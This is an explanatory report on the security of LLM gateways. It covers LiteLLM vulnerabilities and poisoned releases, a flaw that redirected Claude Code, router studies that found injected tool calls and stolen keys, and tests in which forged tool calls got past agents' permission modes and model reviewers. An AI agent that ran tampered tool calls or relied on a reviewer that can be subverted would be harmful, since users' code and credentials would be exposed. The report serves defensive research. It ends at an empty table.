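The security company Check Point published two more LiteLLM flaws on 13 October 2026. One, CVE-2026-35029, was another missing administrator check, on the function that changes the gateway's configuration while it is running. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, even a user with read-only access could exploit it to read files on the server, replace the administrator's login details or make the gateway run outside code. The advisory in OSV (2026) says that no configuration change would protect an operator who could not upgrade.

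CVE-2026-59823 let a user choose where the gateway sent a model request. The gateway still attached the provider key, so a user who chose their own server received the key. Stealing a provider key this way is easier than copying the database, because the attacker does not need the salt key.

TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives the configuration flaw a severity score of 8.7 and the redirection flaw 5.3, which is medium, although ITPro calls both critical. The lower score seems too low for software whose main secrets are provider keys because, as Check Point stressed, these keys give direct, billable access to a provider with no further authentication.

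The October reports urged operators to patch at once, although the fixes had been available since April, according to Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA*. LiteLLM had fixed the configuration flaw in version 1.83.0 and the redirection flaw in 1.83.9. The news mattered mainly to operators who had not upgraded for six months, or who did not know that another product they used contained LiteLLM.

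A related vulnerability, CVE-2026-84377, appeared in September. According to SentinelOne, it again let users send a request to their own server with the operator's provider key attached. LiteLLM deliberately lets users choose a different destination for some requests and should remove that key when they do, but its check missed destinations placed in less obvious parts of the request.

### Redirecting the agent

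An attacker who can make an agent use a different gateway does not need to break into the company's own. Before December 2025, a file in a software project could redirect Claude Code in this way. Donenfeld and Vanunu found the flaw, CVE-2026-21852, for Check Point and describe it in *Caught in the Hook* (2026).

Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file inside the project, so that everyone on a team shares them. These settings can include the gateway's address. When a developer opened an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asked whether they trusted it, but started sending requests before they answered. If an attacker had set the address to their own server, the requests went there with the developer's Anthropic API key in readable form. The requests also appeared to include file names and descriptions of recent code changes.

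The damage could spread beyond that developer. Anthropic lets a team's keys share a workspace of stored files, and Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a thief with one key could read or delete files that colleagues had uploaded, or add others. They demonstrated stealing a key but not forging replies. However, a server that receives an agent's requests in place of the provider can also answer them, so it could return harmful tool calls, as Obsidian's compromised gateway did.

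Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later. GCVE (2026) lists 2.0.65 as the first safe version. Claude Code now sends nothing until the developer has accepted the project. As Donenfeld and Vanunu describe it, the fix delays the requests but does not stop a project from supplying an address, so a developer who accepts a malicious project without reading its settings could still send requests to the attacker's server. They recommend that teams review changes to configuration files as carefully as changes to code.

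## The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March and October 2026

In March and again in October 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM to which they had added malicious code. Victims installed the package from its official source, and the malware then searched their machines for passwords and keys. This is a software supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something the victims install instead of breaking into each victim's system. Upgrading promptly protects a gateway against flaws such as the SQL injection, but many victims of these two attacks received the malware by doing so.

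Developers install LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry, or as a Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs to run. Unless a developer asks for a particular version, the installer normally fetches the newest. PyPI checks that whoever uploads a new version has permission to publish it, but does not guarantee that the code is safe. Projects usually give this permission to a build pipeline, an automated system that tests, packages and publishes the software. An attacker who controls the pipeline or steals its publishing credentials can publish under the project's name.

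### March: a stolen publishing token

The March attack started with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security that LiteLLM ran in its pipeline. In late February, according to the security company SOCRadar, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own build process and stole a privileged access token. Aqua Security replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some of the access survived. On 19 March, a hacking group known as TeamPCP used that access to plant malicious code in Trivy.

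In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaffer explain how the altered Trivy scanner reached LiteLLM's publishing credentials. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, so it ran the malicious one. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which let the scanner read secrets that only the publishing step needed. Those secrets were long-lived, so the attackers could use them later from their own machines. They uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code.

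In LiteLLM's account, users got the public package they asked for, but the attackers had uploaded it with LiteLLM's own credentials. Dholakia and Jaffer presented this as their understanding while the investigation continued, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives the same explanation. One news report instead attributed the attack to dependency confusion, in which a build system fetches an attacker's public package because it has the same name as a company's private one.

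The malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway's server code. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and cryptocurrency wallets. It also installed a backdoor and tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines on which many companies run their services.

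A bug exposed the attack by making the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026). Callum McMahon of Futuresearch discovered the tampering after the package crashed inside Cursor, a code editor. He had not chosen to install LiteLLM; a plugin had installed it, according to HackerNoon (2026). The attackers also controlled a GitHub account with access to LiteLLM's projects, and Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that they used it to close the public warning and make 70 private repositories public.

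Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaffer say PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes after the first upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says they were available for at least two hours, and Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's advice applied whichever account is right, because it covered anyone who had installed the package without specifying a version before 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages. The official Docker image was safe because it used fixed versions of its components.

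The number of victims is also uncertain. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. CloudSEK, another security company, estimated that the attack exposed close to 2,500 organisations. These figures cover organisations whose data or accounts were at risk, and the attackers may not have entered every organisation's systems. A post on DEV Community, where developers publish their own articles, identifies Mercor as the first named victim and says the attackers took four terabytes of data, but it is a weak source for such a large figure.

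### October: a key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository, signed its Docker images and adopted PyPI's trusted publishing, which accepts uploads from a named build process without a permanent password. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could approve a release, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM: Gekaperte Pipeline verteilt Schadcode*. These measures dealt with the weaknesses that TeamPCP had exploited, but in October an attacker took over the new release process.

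*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a system for running coding agents. LiteLLM noticed the mistake quickly, overwrote the published file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But it never revoked the master key, so anyone who had copied the key could still use it.

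The attacker used the key on 10 October and found a GitHub token inside the platform. LiteLLM had put the token there so that agents could propose code changes, which needs only limited permissions. But it belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave control of all the organisation's repositories. It came from GitHub's command-line tool, which obtains a token after the user has passed two-factor authentication. GitHub therefore did not ask for a second factor when the attacker made sensitive changes.

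The attacker used the owner's access to run build jobs that collected other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who could maintain LiteLLM's code. The attacker then proposed a change that would make the release process take its source code from a different repository. The proposal failed because LiteLLM tightly restricted who could approve such changes, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and made the change directly. The new source was an imitation repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen.

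The release still needed approval. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had suspended the rule about the office laptop so that it could publish bug fixes more often, which left any two engineers able to start and approve a release. The approval rule required two accounts but could not establish that two people were using them, so the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

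Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the laptop rule anyway. He thinks the attacker used separate accounts to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. Keeping the rule might therefore have made the attack easier to notice, but would not necessarily have stopped it.

LiteLLM's pipeline published the poisoned version 1.107.0 on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October and as Docker images seven minutes later. Several security companies spotted the malware within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, which was 6 am in California. The PyPI package was available for 1 hour and 44 minutes, until 13:23. The last Docker image stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

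### 49,000 downloads and the first use of stolen keys

The malicious PyPI package received about 49,000 downloads, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) attributes to Wiz and the download service ClickPy. Like LiteLLM's usual download figures, the count includes repeated downloads by automated build systems, so it is not the number of victims. It also excludes the Docker images.

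At its usual rate, LiteLLM would have been downloaded more than 200,000 times while the package was available. Most users and build systems were therefore probably requesting an older version, which would have protected them.

As in 1.82.8, the malware in 1.107.0 ran whenever Python started. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the malware used files that Python runs automatically to steal credentials. It searched for browser passwords, cloud credentials and the login files of coding agents such as Codex and Claude. On a machine running a gateway, it also queried LiteLLM's database for stored provider keys.

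The malware also copied environment variables, where operators commonly keep the salt key needed to decrypt stored credentials. The security company Socket cautioned that the code shows what the attacker wanted but doesn't prove that the attack worked on any particular gateway.

Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' machines, according to Help Net Security, or after the package was uploaded, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The attacker checked which AI models the accounts could use, which suggests LLMjacking, and in a few cases then listed the users and access keys in the victim's account. A company that replaced its keys the next morning could already have been too late. Martin wrote on 26 October that no organisation had publicly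 confirmed a breach linked to the release.

A second component of the malware checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of a server from which to download more code. Socket found the file empty on 21 October, and Ankura (2026) reports that researchers saw only test values before GitHub removed it. The attacker could have used this component to run any program on the infected machines, but there is no sign that it delivered one.

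### The theory about gateway logs

LiteLLM's first explanation of how the October attacker got in was wrong. On the day of the release, the company reported an unfamiliar user account on an internal gateway that was reachable from the internet. It suspected that the attacker had entered through a recently patched vulnerability and taken GitHub tokens from the gateway's logs.

Two days later, Wang's analysis replaced this theory. The owner's token had come from the Agent Platform, which the attacker entered with the leaked master key, and the two engineers' tokens had come from the build jobs. LiteLLM kept the original post online with a note that parts of it were inaccurate or incomplete. The correction matters to other operators because the first theory implied that an attacker could have reached their GitHub accounts through an unpatched gateway that logged replies.

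The risk that LiteLLM described in the first post is real, although it did not cause this attack. The company had seen Claude Code sessions in which a reply contained the user's GitHub token. A token can reach the model in a command's output, and the model may copy it into a tool call if it then writes a command that needs the token. A gateway that logs full replies also stores the token.

A confirmed leak had already exposed callers' keys in LiteLLM's logs in March. LiteLLM reports that some custom content rules returned the whole request to the gateway, which logged it with the header containing the caller's key. Administrators could read these keys in the spending logs. If a company using the gateway sent its records to a separate monitoring system, anyone with access to that system could also read the keys.

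A GitHub token in such a log is more dangerous than a virtual key, because the token can give access to a company's source code and the gateway cannot limit or revoke it. Operators can mask secrets before storing a log, but a filter that looks for familiar formats will miss secrets in other formats. Operators also need to restrict who can read the logs, and to delete logs that are no longer useful.

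### Which safeguards would have stopped the attacks

Several ordinary measures would have stopped the March attack. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to an exact copy, the pipeline would not have run the malicious one. Pinning to a version label might not have been enough, because TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 labels on one Trivy component to malicious code. A cryptographic hash is safer because it identifies the contents. Running Trivy in a separate environment would have kept it from reaching the publishing credentials, and trusted publishing would have left no permanent PyPI token to steal.

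HackerNoon also criticises LiteLLM for not replacing its credentials in the five days after Trivy's compromise became public. Replacing them would have made any token stolen earlier useless, but the new credentials would have been exposed too unless LiteLLM stopped running the malicious scanner. HackerNoon's broader recommendation, to replace self-hosted gateways with a commercial service, deserves some caution because the article promotes one. A customer of a hosted gateway does not install the package, but has to trust the operator with every prompt and provider key.

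Revoking the master key in May would have stopped the October attack at its first step. A GitHub token that could only propose changes would also have stopped the attack, because LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the attacker's proposal until the attacker used the owner's power to override them. Dholakia and Jaffer called the new Agent Platform their "biggest bet yet" in *May Townhall Updates*, while Wang describes it as experimental. Either way, it should not have held a credential that could change the release process.

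Someone who checked only the digital signature would have accepted the malicious image, because the signature confirms that LiteLLM's pipeline produced an image, and the pipeline had produced this one. But the build record listed the imitation repository as the source, so an automated check that accepted only the genuine repository would have rejected the image.

Comparing the PyPI packages with the public source code on GitHub would have exposed both attacks. The malicious March versions had no matching GitHub release, and the October package contained three files that were not in the clean GitHub version.

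A rule against installing packages less than a day old would also have protected users, because PyPI removed the malicious packages within hours in both cases. The Japanese company GMO Flatt Security says none of its customers were harmed in October because its product holds back new PyPI packages for three days, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026).

Waiting to install a new version is risky when it fixes a serious flaw. The first attempt to exploit the SQL injection in LiteLLM came 36 hours after the automatic alert, so a company that delays updates by three days would need a way to install urgent fixes sooner.

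### Why upgrading did not remove the danger

Credentials that the malware has already sent to the attacker remain valid until their owner revokes them, even if the victim installs a clean version. LiteLLM and the security companies therefore told victims to replace every password and key that the affected machine could reach, including those unrelated to LiteLLM.

In October, upgrading in the usual way could also make things worse, because Python's package installer is itself a Python program and starting it ran the malware again. Even checking which version was installed could run it. LiteLLM advised victims to delete the malicious files without using Python, stop the background process and preferably rebuild the whole environment with version 1.106.2. In March, victims also had to look for the backdoor and for anything the malware had installed elsewhere in their Kubernetes clusters.

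Victims also had to clean up thoroughly, because a missed credential can lead to another attack, as one had at both Aqua Security and LiteLLM.

### Arrests and changes to the release process

Australian police have charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March campaign. The October attacker remains unidentified, and Ankura reported that nobody had established a link between the two attacks.

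After the October release, LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its internal tokens. It replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. In mid-November it stopped using a stored signing key, so there is no longer one to steal. This would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker did not need to steal the key. The genuine pipeline would still have signed the malicious code.

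LiteLLM also plans to distribute fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry before publishing them. The company argues that attackers can use AI agents to work out a vulnerability from a public fix before users have time to upgrade. Organisations with access to the registry could upgrade early, but everyone else would run the vulnerable version for longer without knowing about the flaw. Attackers would also have a reason to target the registry, since anyone who broke in could study the fixes before most users had them.

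## A test of 428 commercial routers

The attackers who targeted LiteLLM had to break into a gateway or its release process to steal anything, but a dishonest operator can already read all the traffic. To find out how many operators abuse that access, Liu and colleagues tested 428 third-party gateways, which they call routers, and published the results in April 2026. Nine of the gateways inserted malicious code into models' replies. With 17 of the gateways, someone later used keys that the researchers had planted in the traffic.

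### Two classes of attack

Liu and colleagues divide the attacks into payload injection and secret exfiltration. In payload injection, the gateway tampers with tool calls in the model's response so that the agent runs a command or installs software the attacker chose. In secret exfiltration, the gateway forwards everything unchanged but copies the passwords and keys it finds.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on the full paper, explains that agents accept an altered tool call because the gateway changes the contents but keeps the tool's name and the format the agent's software expects. Exfiltration is even harder to notice because the agent receives exactly what the model produced.

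The paper describes two variants of payload injection. One targets dependencies, the outside packages a project relies on. When the model's reply includes a command to install a package, the gateway replaces the package's name with that of a malicious one the attacker has already published. The malicious package can stay in the developer's local cache, so the danger may continue after the developer stops using the gateway. In the other variant, the gateway alters replies only under conditions its operator has chosen.

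### How the researchers tested the gateways

The 28 paid gateways came from online sellers and the 400 free ones from public communities, most of them Chinese-language. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but access to Claude sells well on shopping apps such as Taobao, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), another commentary on the paper, mentions Taobao sellers with more than 30,000 repeat purchases.

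The researchers opened an account with each gateway and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox. They gave the agent a random selection of tasks, some their own and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a public set of command-line exercises. In such tasks, a model issues ordinary shell commands, installs packages and edits files. The sandbox executed every tool call returned through the gateway and recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate analysis agent then classified each suspicious execution as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

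A gateway normally reaches the model through its own account, so the researchers could not compare each reply with the original and had to judge tool calls by their effects. They counted a gateway as injecting code only if it had turned a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled, which excludes harmless reformatting.

### How canary credentials reveal copying

To detect gateways that only copy secrets, which running the tool calls cannot expose, the researchers sent canary credentials through each gateway. These were keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts that the researchers controlled and monitored for activity. Nobody else had a legitimate reason to use the keys, so any activity meant that someone had taken them from the traffic. The researchers also planted the private key to a wallet holding less than $50 of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

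A canary detects when someone uses a secret, but not when someone only reads it. The test would miss an operator who stored a key without trying it, or who read only the source code and prompts. More gateways may have copied secrets than the test found.

The method also does not identify the thief. *The Cost of Proxies* points out that a gateway may forward requests through others, any of which could have leaked the key, and that an automated credential scanner could also have used the key. The 17 gateways are therefore better understood as 17 routes on which a key was unsafe. The user's loss is the same either way, but the operator the user chose may not be responsible.

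### Results for paid and free gateways

| What the researchers observed | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a tool call | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Malicious code only under chosen conditions | 0 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Later use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 (4.3%) |
| Theft from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 (0.3%) |

The two gateways in the second row are among the eight in the first. The other categories may also overlap, so adding the rows does not give the total number of dishonest gateways.

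The higher injection rate among the 28 paid gateways comes from a single case, which is too little evidence to tell whether paid or free gateways are safer. Even if the 28 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate would be about 0.1% to 18%, compared with 0.9% to 3.9% for the free ones.

The test found no credential theft among the 28 paid gateways, but this is also weak evidence that they are safer. If paid gateways stole keys as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would still contain no cases about 30% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that paying buys a more stable service but does not prove that tool calls arrive unaltered.

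The injection counts are probably too low as well, because the researchers could test only a limited number of situations. They acknowledge that a gateway may have injected only under conditions that their tasks did not meet, so one that passed the test may still be malicious.

### Which gateways the figures describe

The sample came from the part of the market where users are most likely to encounter a dishonest operator. *The Cost of Proxies* calls it a convenience sample from the grey market. Liu and colleagues define routers broadly, including LiteLLM, OpenRouter and Amazon's model service, but they excluded company and invitation-only installations from the study.

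The rates are therefore weak evidence about a large hosted aggregator such as OpenRouter. The company would lose a valuable business if someone caught it altering code, whereas an anonymous reseller can close one shop and open another. Large aggregators carry other risks, but we can't estimate them from a 2% rate of deliberate injection among free services.

A company that hosts its own gateway has no outside operator at that point in the route, but the LiteLLM cases show that intruders and malicious updates can still give someone else control of the gateway. How often that happens depends on the software's flaws and how quickly the company patches them, neither of which Liu and colleagues measured.

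The market that Liu and colleagues sampled is large. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru first confirmed 10,867 of these services over eight days, and later more than 80,000. Of the first group, 87% ran an open-source program called sub2api, one of the two programs that dominated Liu and colleagues' sample of free routers. But operators who run the same software may not be equally honest, so applying the 2% rate to all 80,000 would be a guess.

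### A leaked key and a set of decoys

Liu and colleagues also investigated how traffic from an apparently honest gateway could reach people who should not see it. In the first of two further studies, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that gateway operators use. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and their traffic included more than seven sessions of the coding agent Codex. At least one session contained several different credentials.

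An operator that adds a leaked key to its supply, perhaps seeing it only as cheap access to a model, sends its customers' requests through someone else's account. The account's owner may be able to read those requests. The researchers could not always tell from the provider's logs whether a gateway operator had used their key directly, an unrelated person had found it, or it had entered a longer chain of resellers. The study shows how much one reused key can expose, but it does not measure how many operators use stolen keys.

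For the second study, the researchers set up weakly protected gateways at 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Liu and colleagues attribute these to both scanning and attempts to get free access, and do not treat each one as a targeted attack.

After people got into the decoys, they began using them as working gateways, and other people's agents sent about 2 billion tokens through them. The researchers could see 13 gigabytes of prompts and replies, including 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

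In all 440 sessions, the agent could run shell commands, and a malicious operator could have altered those commands. In 401 sessions (91%), the agent was on auto-approval, so a forged command would have run without anyone's consent. The researchers established this without attacking the users, and according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they kept only totals and scrambled identifiers from the traffic.

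The people running these sessions had probably never heard of the gateways that were reading their code.

### Why the user sees only the first gateway

Access to models often passes through several sellers. In an example from the paper, a developer buys from a Taobao reseller, who buys from a larger aggregator, which sends the request through OpenRouter to the company hosting the model. The reseller, the aggregator, OpenRouter and the host can each read the whole exchange.

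The developer's settings contain only the reseller's address. TLS confirms only that the agent has reached that address, so the agent doesn't learn where the request goes next. The provider sees the last gateway and the account that pays, but often not the person who wrote the prompt.

An honest reseller can deliver a malicious reply if the aggregator it buys from alters a tool call, because the altered message is correctly formatted and the reseller has no original to compare it with. Switching resellers may not help, since both may buy from the same source. Liu and colleagues ask providers to sign their replies, which would let the agent detect such a change.

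Low prices encourage these arrangements. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that charges 5% to 15% of the official price for Claude. According to its advertisements, the service collects accounts with free introductory credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new customers, and assigns each request to one of them. The user cannot see which account is used. Researchers at Okta, an identity security company, warn that the operator might leak or sell customers' prompts.

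Sharing an account can also expose information even when every operator in the chain is honest. Providers cache the processed beginning of a long prompt so that they can handle the same text with less computation next time, and they tell the customer how much they reused. If a gateway sends all its users' requests through one provider account, the provider may treat those users as a single customer. One user can then learn that another has already sent a particular text, such as a company's confidential instructions.

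In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. None separated its users' provider credentials by default, and all five exposed this information when users shared a credential. On OpenRouter, 12 of 28 tested models exposed it in tests where the researchers used their own accounts as both the spy and the victim. Under one set of controlled conditions, they could reconstruct part of an unknown text.

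A gateway can prevent this by giving each user a separate cache, but its operator cannot guarantee privacy if a later gateway removes the separation. Sun and colleagues found that a second gateway could overwrite the label that kept users apart and let them see each other's cached prompts again.

### A later test that found no injected code

Wu and colleagues published the closest thing to a replication in November 2026. They compared resellers' answers with those of the official services and also searched for injected code at 20 gateways. Over two rounds, they screened 3,332 replies to requests for code and installation instructions and confirmed no injections.

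This result does not contradict the April study. Across all 428 gateways, 2.1% injected code. At that rate, a random group of 20 would contain none that did about 65% of the time. The samples also differed, because Wu and colleagues chose services with an English interface, public prices and payment by card or PayPal, which probably excluded many of the sellers that Liu and colleagues tested.

The tasks were also less likely to provoke an attack, because Wu and colleagues sent separate requests and did not execute tool calls, plant secrets or hold long conversations. For this reason, they warn against pooling their results with those of the earlier study. Their finding is useful evidence about ordinary coding requests to these 20 services in that period, but nobody has yet repeated the full April test on a comparable sample.

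In the first round, four gateways unexpectedly returned tool calls even though the requests had told the model not to use tools. The calls named a dummy tool that did nothing, and 24 of the 30 came from one gateway. The official services returned none, and the problem did not recur in the second round. The researchers could not tell whether a gateway had added the calls, failed to forward the restriction or mistranslated the reply. Whatever the cause, an agent that assumes every returned call is permitted could act on one.

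Five gateways also reported thousands more input tokens than the official services did. For one question that the official service counted as 36 tokens, three gateways reported more than 4,400. The gateways may have added hidden instructions to each request or falsified the counts. At one of the five, the researchers confirmed from the account balance that customers paid for the extra tokens.

### When a different model answers

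*Real Money, Fake Models*, the audit that found a "GPT-5" resembling GLM-4-9B, identified 17 unofficial services that had supplied models for 187 academic papers. In the three services it examined closely, 11 of 24 models (46%) matched the fingerprint of a model other than the one advertised.

Fraud plausibly explains some of these mismatches, but not all. In four of the 11 cases, the fingerprint matched a newer or larger model from the same family. For example, one service's GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5. A seller has little reason to provide a better model than customers paid for, so some of these cases may be test errors or changes made for convenience. In a controlled trial with known models, the fingerprinting method wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time.

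A matching fingerprint did not guarantee correct answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical examination questions correctly through Google's service but about 37% through each of the three unofficial ones, even though the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. *Real Money, Fake Models* does not establish the cause, but changed settings or instructions could have made the answers worse without a change of model.

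In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) also found large differences among ten commercial gateways. They trained a program to recognise 24 models from the way each solved problems and recalled facts. It recognised GPT-5 in 97% of replies from the official service. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5. The program recognised it in more than 90% of replies from four of them, but in only 13% of replies from the worst.

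Lin and colleagues also tested whether the gateways preserved earlier information in long conversations. Near the end of a 25-turn conversation, GPT-4o passed the memory check in all five attempts through the official service, but in only one of five through one gateway. A weaker model might have answered in its place, or the gateway might have silently dropped part of the conversation to save money. For an agent, the dropped part could include a restriction on what it may do.

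Substitution is harder to detect when a gateway sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this that uses 200 requests. When a substitute answered 10% of them, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 6.9%. The trials used open-weight models, which an auditor can run independently to check the replies. *KBF* reached a 95% detection rate in simulations where a substitute answered as few as 15% of requests, using questions that need no access to the model itself.

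Detection also depends on how similar the substitute is to the original model. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the test detected the substitution when the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a quarter of the answers in place of GPT-6 Astra. But when the substitute was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family as Astra, the test flagged it only 4% of the time, and it still missed more than a fifth of cases when Luna gave half the answers.

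## What coding agents do with altered replies

Nine of the 428 gateways that Liu and colleagues tested put malicious code into tool calls, but an agent might still refuse to run it. In July 2026 Fu and colleagues tested whether four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) would stop such calls. They sent the agents 400 malicious tool calls through their own gateway, and without added defences no agent stopped any of them.

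### Produced, delivered and executed

Fu and colleagues distinguish between the reply the provider produced, the reply the gateway delivered and the action the agent executed. On a direct connection, the produced and delivered replies are identical, but a gateway can make them differ.

Suppose a model's reply tells the agent to open a test file, and the gateway changes this into an instruction to install a package. The provider's records show the original instruction, while the agent's records show the altered one. Both records are accurate, so someone has to compare them to see the change.

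According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues sent 1,000 requests for each type of attack through the agents Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. None of the four checked whether a reply was intact. Altered commands arrived in a valid format every time, and commands with a swapped package name did so 99.6% of the time. The tests followed replies only as far as delivery, so these figures do not measure how many commands would have run. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have blocked them.

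To observe that last step, Fu and colleagues built a test system called SIDEL. It records an agent's ordinary work on a task and then replays the same model replies, which keeps random variation in the model's answers from being mistaken for an effect of tampering. In each run, the gateway altered the reply at one randomly chosen turn. The tasks were three real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a public collection of problems reported on GitHub. Testing 400 malicious calls on all three tasks took 1,200 runs per configuration.

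The researchers wrote the malicious calls by hand, 100 for each of four aims: running hostile code, adding faulty code to the project, stealing private data and attacking the software supply chain. Of the 400 calls, 277 were shell commands, 74 created a file and 49 edited one. The researchers chose these proportions, which do not show how often real attackers use each method.

### Four levels of alteration

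Fu and colleagues altered the replies at four levels, which differ in how much a developer reading along would notice.

At the lowest level, the model's explanation disappears and the agent performs an action without a stated reason. At the second level, the agent explains and carries out its intended work, but also performs an extra action that the explanation does not mention. A developer could notice the extra action by comparing the explanation with the list of actions.

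At the third level, the explanation also presents the malicious action as a sensible part of the task. At the fourth, the genuine and malicious parts read as one continuous answer. A developer would have to recognise that the action itself was wrong, because the surrounding text gives no warning.

### No agent stopped an injected call

In this study, a defence succeeds only if it denies the malicious tool call before the agent executes it. The score is the number of denied calls divided by the 1,200 injected ones. A call that ran counts as a failure even if it did no damage or the model or developer detected it afterwards.

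All four agents scored 0% at all four levels in their most permissive modes. This is unsurprising because those modes are designed to run tool calls without asking, but it confirms that the agents did not separately check where a reply came from.

Fu and colleagues also tested more cautious modes, which scored 0% as well. These were Claude Code's plan, accept-edits and auto modes, Codex's Auto mode, Cursor's Auto-review and OpenCode's Plan mode.

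Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to let the agent read a project without changing it. Fu and colleagues found that the restriction was only an instruction to the model. The agent's software therefore executed a forged tool call, which does not come from the model and so is not affected by the instruction.

In several other modes, a model reviews each action, and those review requests passed through the same gateway as everything else. Obsidian Security had already exploited this arrangement in its demonstration on Claude Code. Fu and colleagues attribute the failure of automated review in their own test to the same arrangement. They do not explain why shell commands ran in accept-edits mode, whose name implies that only edits are approved automatically.

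The 0% for auto mode is far below the 89% of dangerous commands that the mode's classifier blocked in Anthropic's own test. Besides using an untrusted gateway, Fu and colleagues connected the agents to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi series and Alibaba's Qwen series, and none from Anthropic or OpenAI. Their result is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails for a typical Claude Code user, but it shows that automated review can fail completely when it depends on an untrusted gateway.

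The study left out Claude Code's manual mode because a person's decisions would have affected the results. It therefore provides no evidence about how many of these calls an attentive developer would have refused.

### Changing the model made no difference

Fu and colleagues then kept Claude Code in bypass mode and changed only the model behind it. The score was 0% with Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi-2.7 Code and both the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, which is to be expected when the gateway replaces the model's reply.

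The agents mostly still finished their work. The share of tasks they completed fell by 0.91 percentage points with each DeepSeek model and by about 7.3 points with Kimi and Qwen. Runs were 0.3 to 2.1 turns longer on average. A developer who judges the agent by whether the bug is fixed would have little reason to suspect that replies had been altered.

In one run, the agent was investigating a false alarm in SQLFluff, a tool that checks SQL code. It had read the relevant rule and was looking through the tests when, on the fourth turn, a forged call made it download and run a program unrelated to the bug. The program ran without prior review, and the agent then continued with the task.

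### Adding an allowlist or a second reviewer

Fu and colleagues next added two defences to Claude Code, again in bypass mode. The first was an allowlist, which let a tool call through only if every web domain and software package it named was on an approved list. The second was a separate language model, which received a summary of the task and the recent tool calls and judged what the new call would do. They connected this model directly to its provider so that the gateway could not alter its verdict.

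The table shows the share of injected calls that each defence stopped. The last column gives the share of each defence's blocks that hit harmless calls, as a range over the four levels.

| Defence | No explanation | Extra action | Matching explanation | Seamless reply | Blocks that hit harmless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
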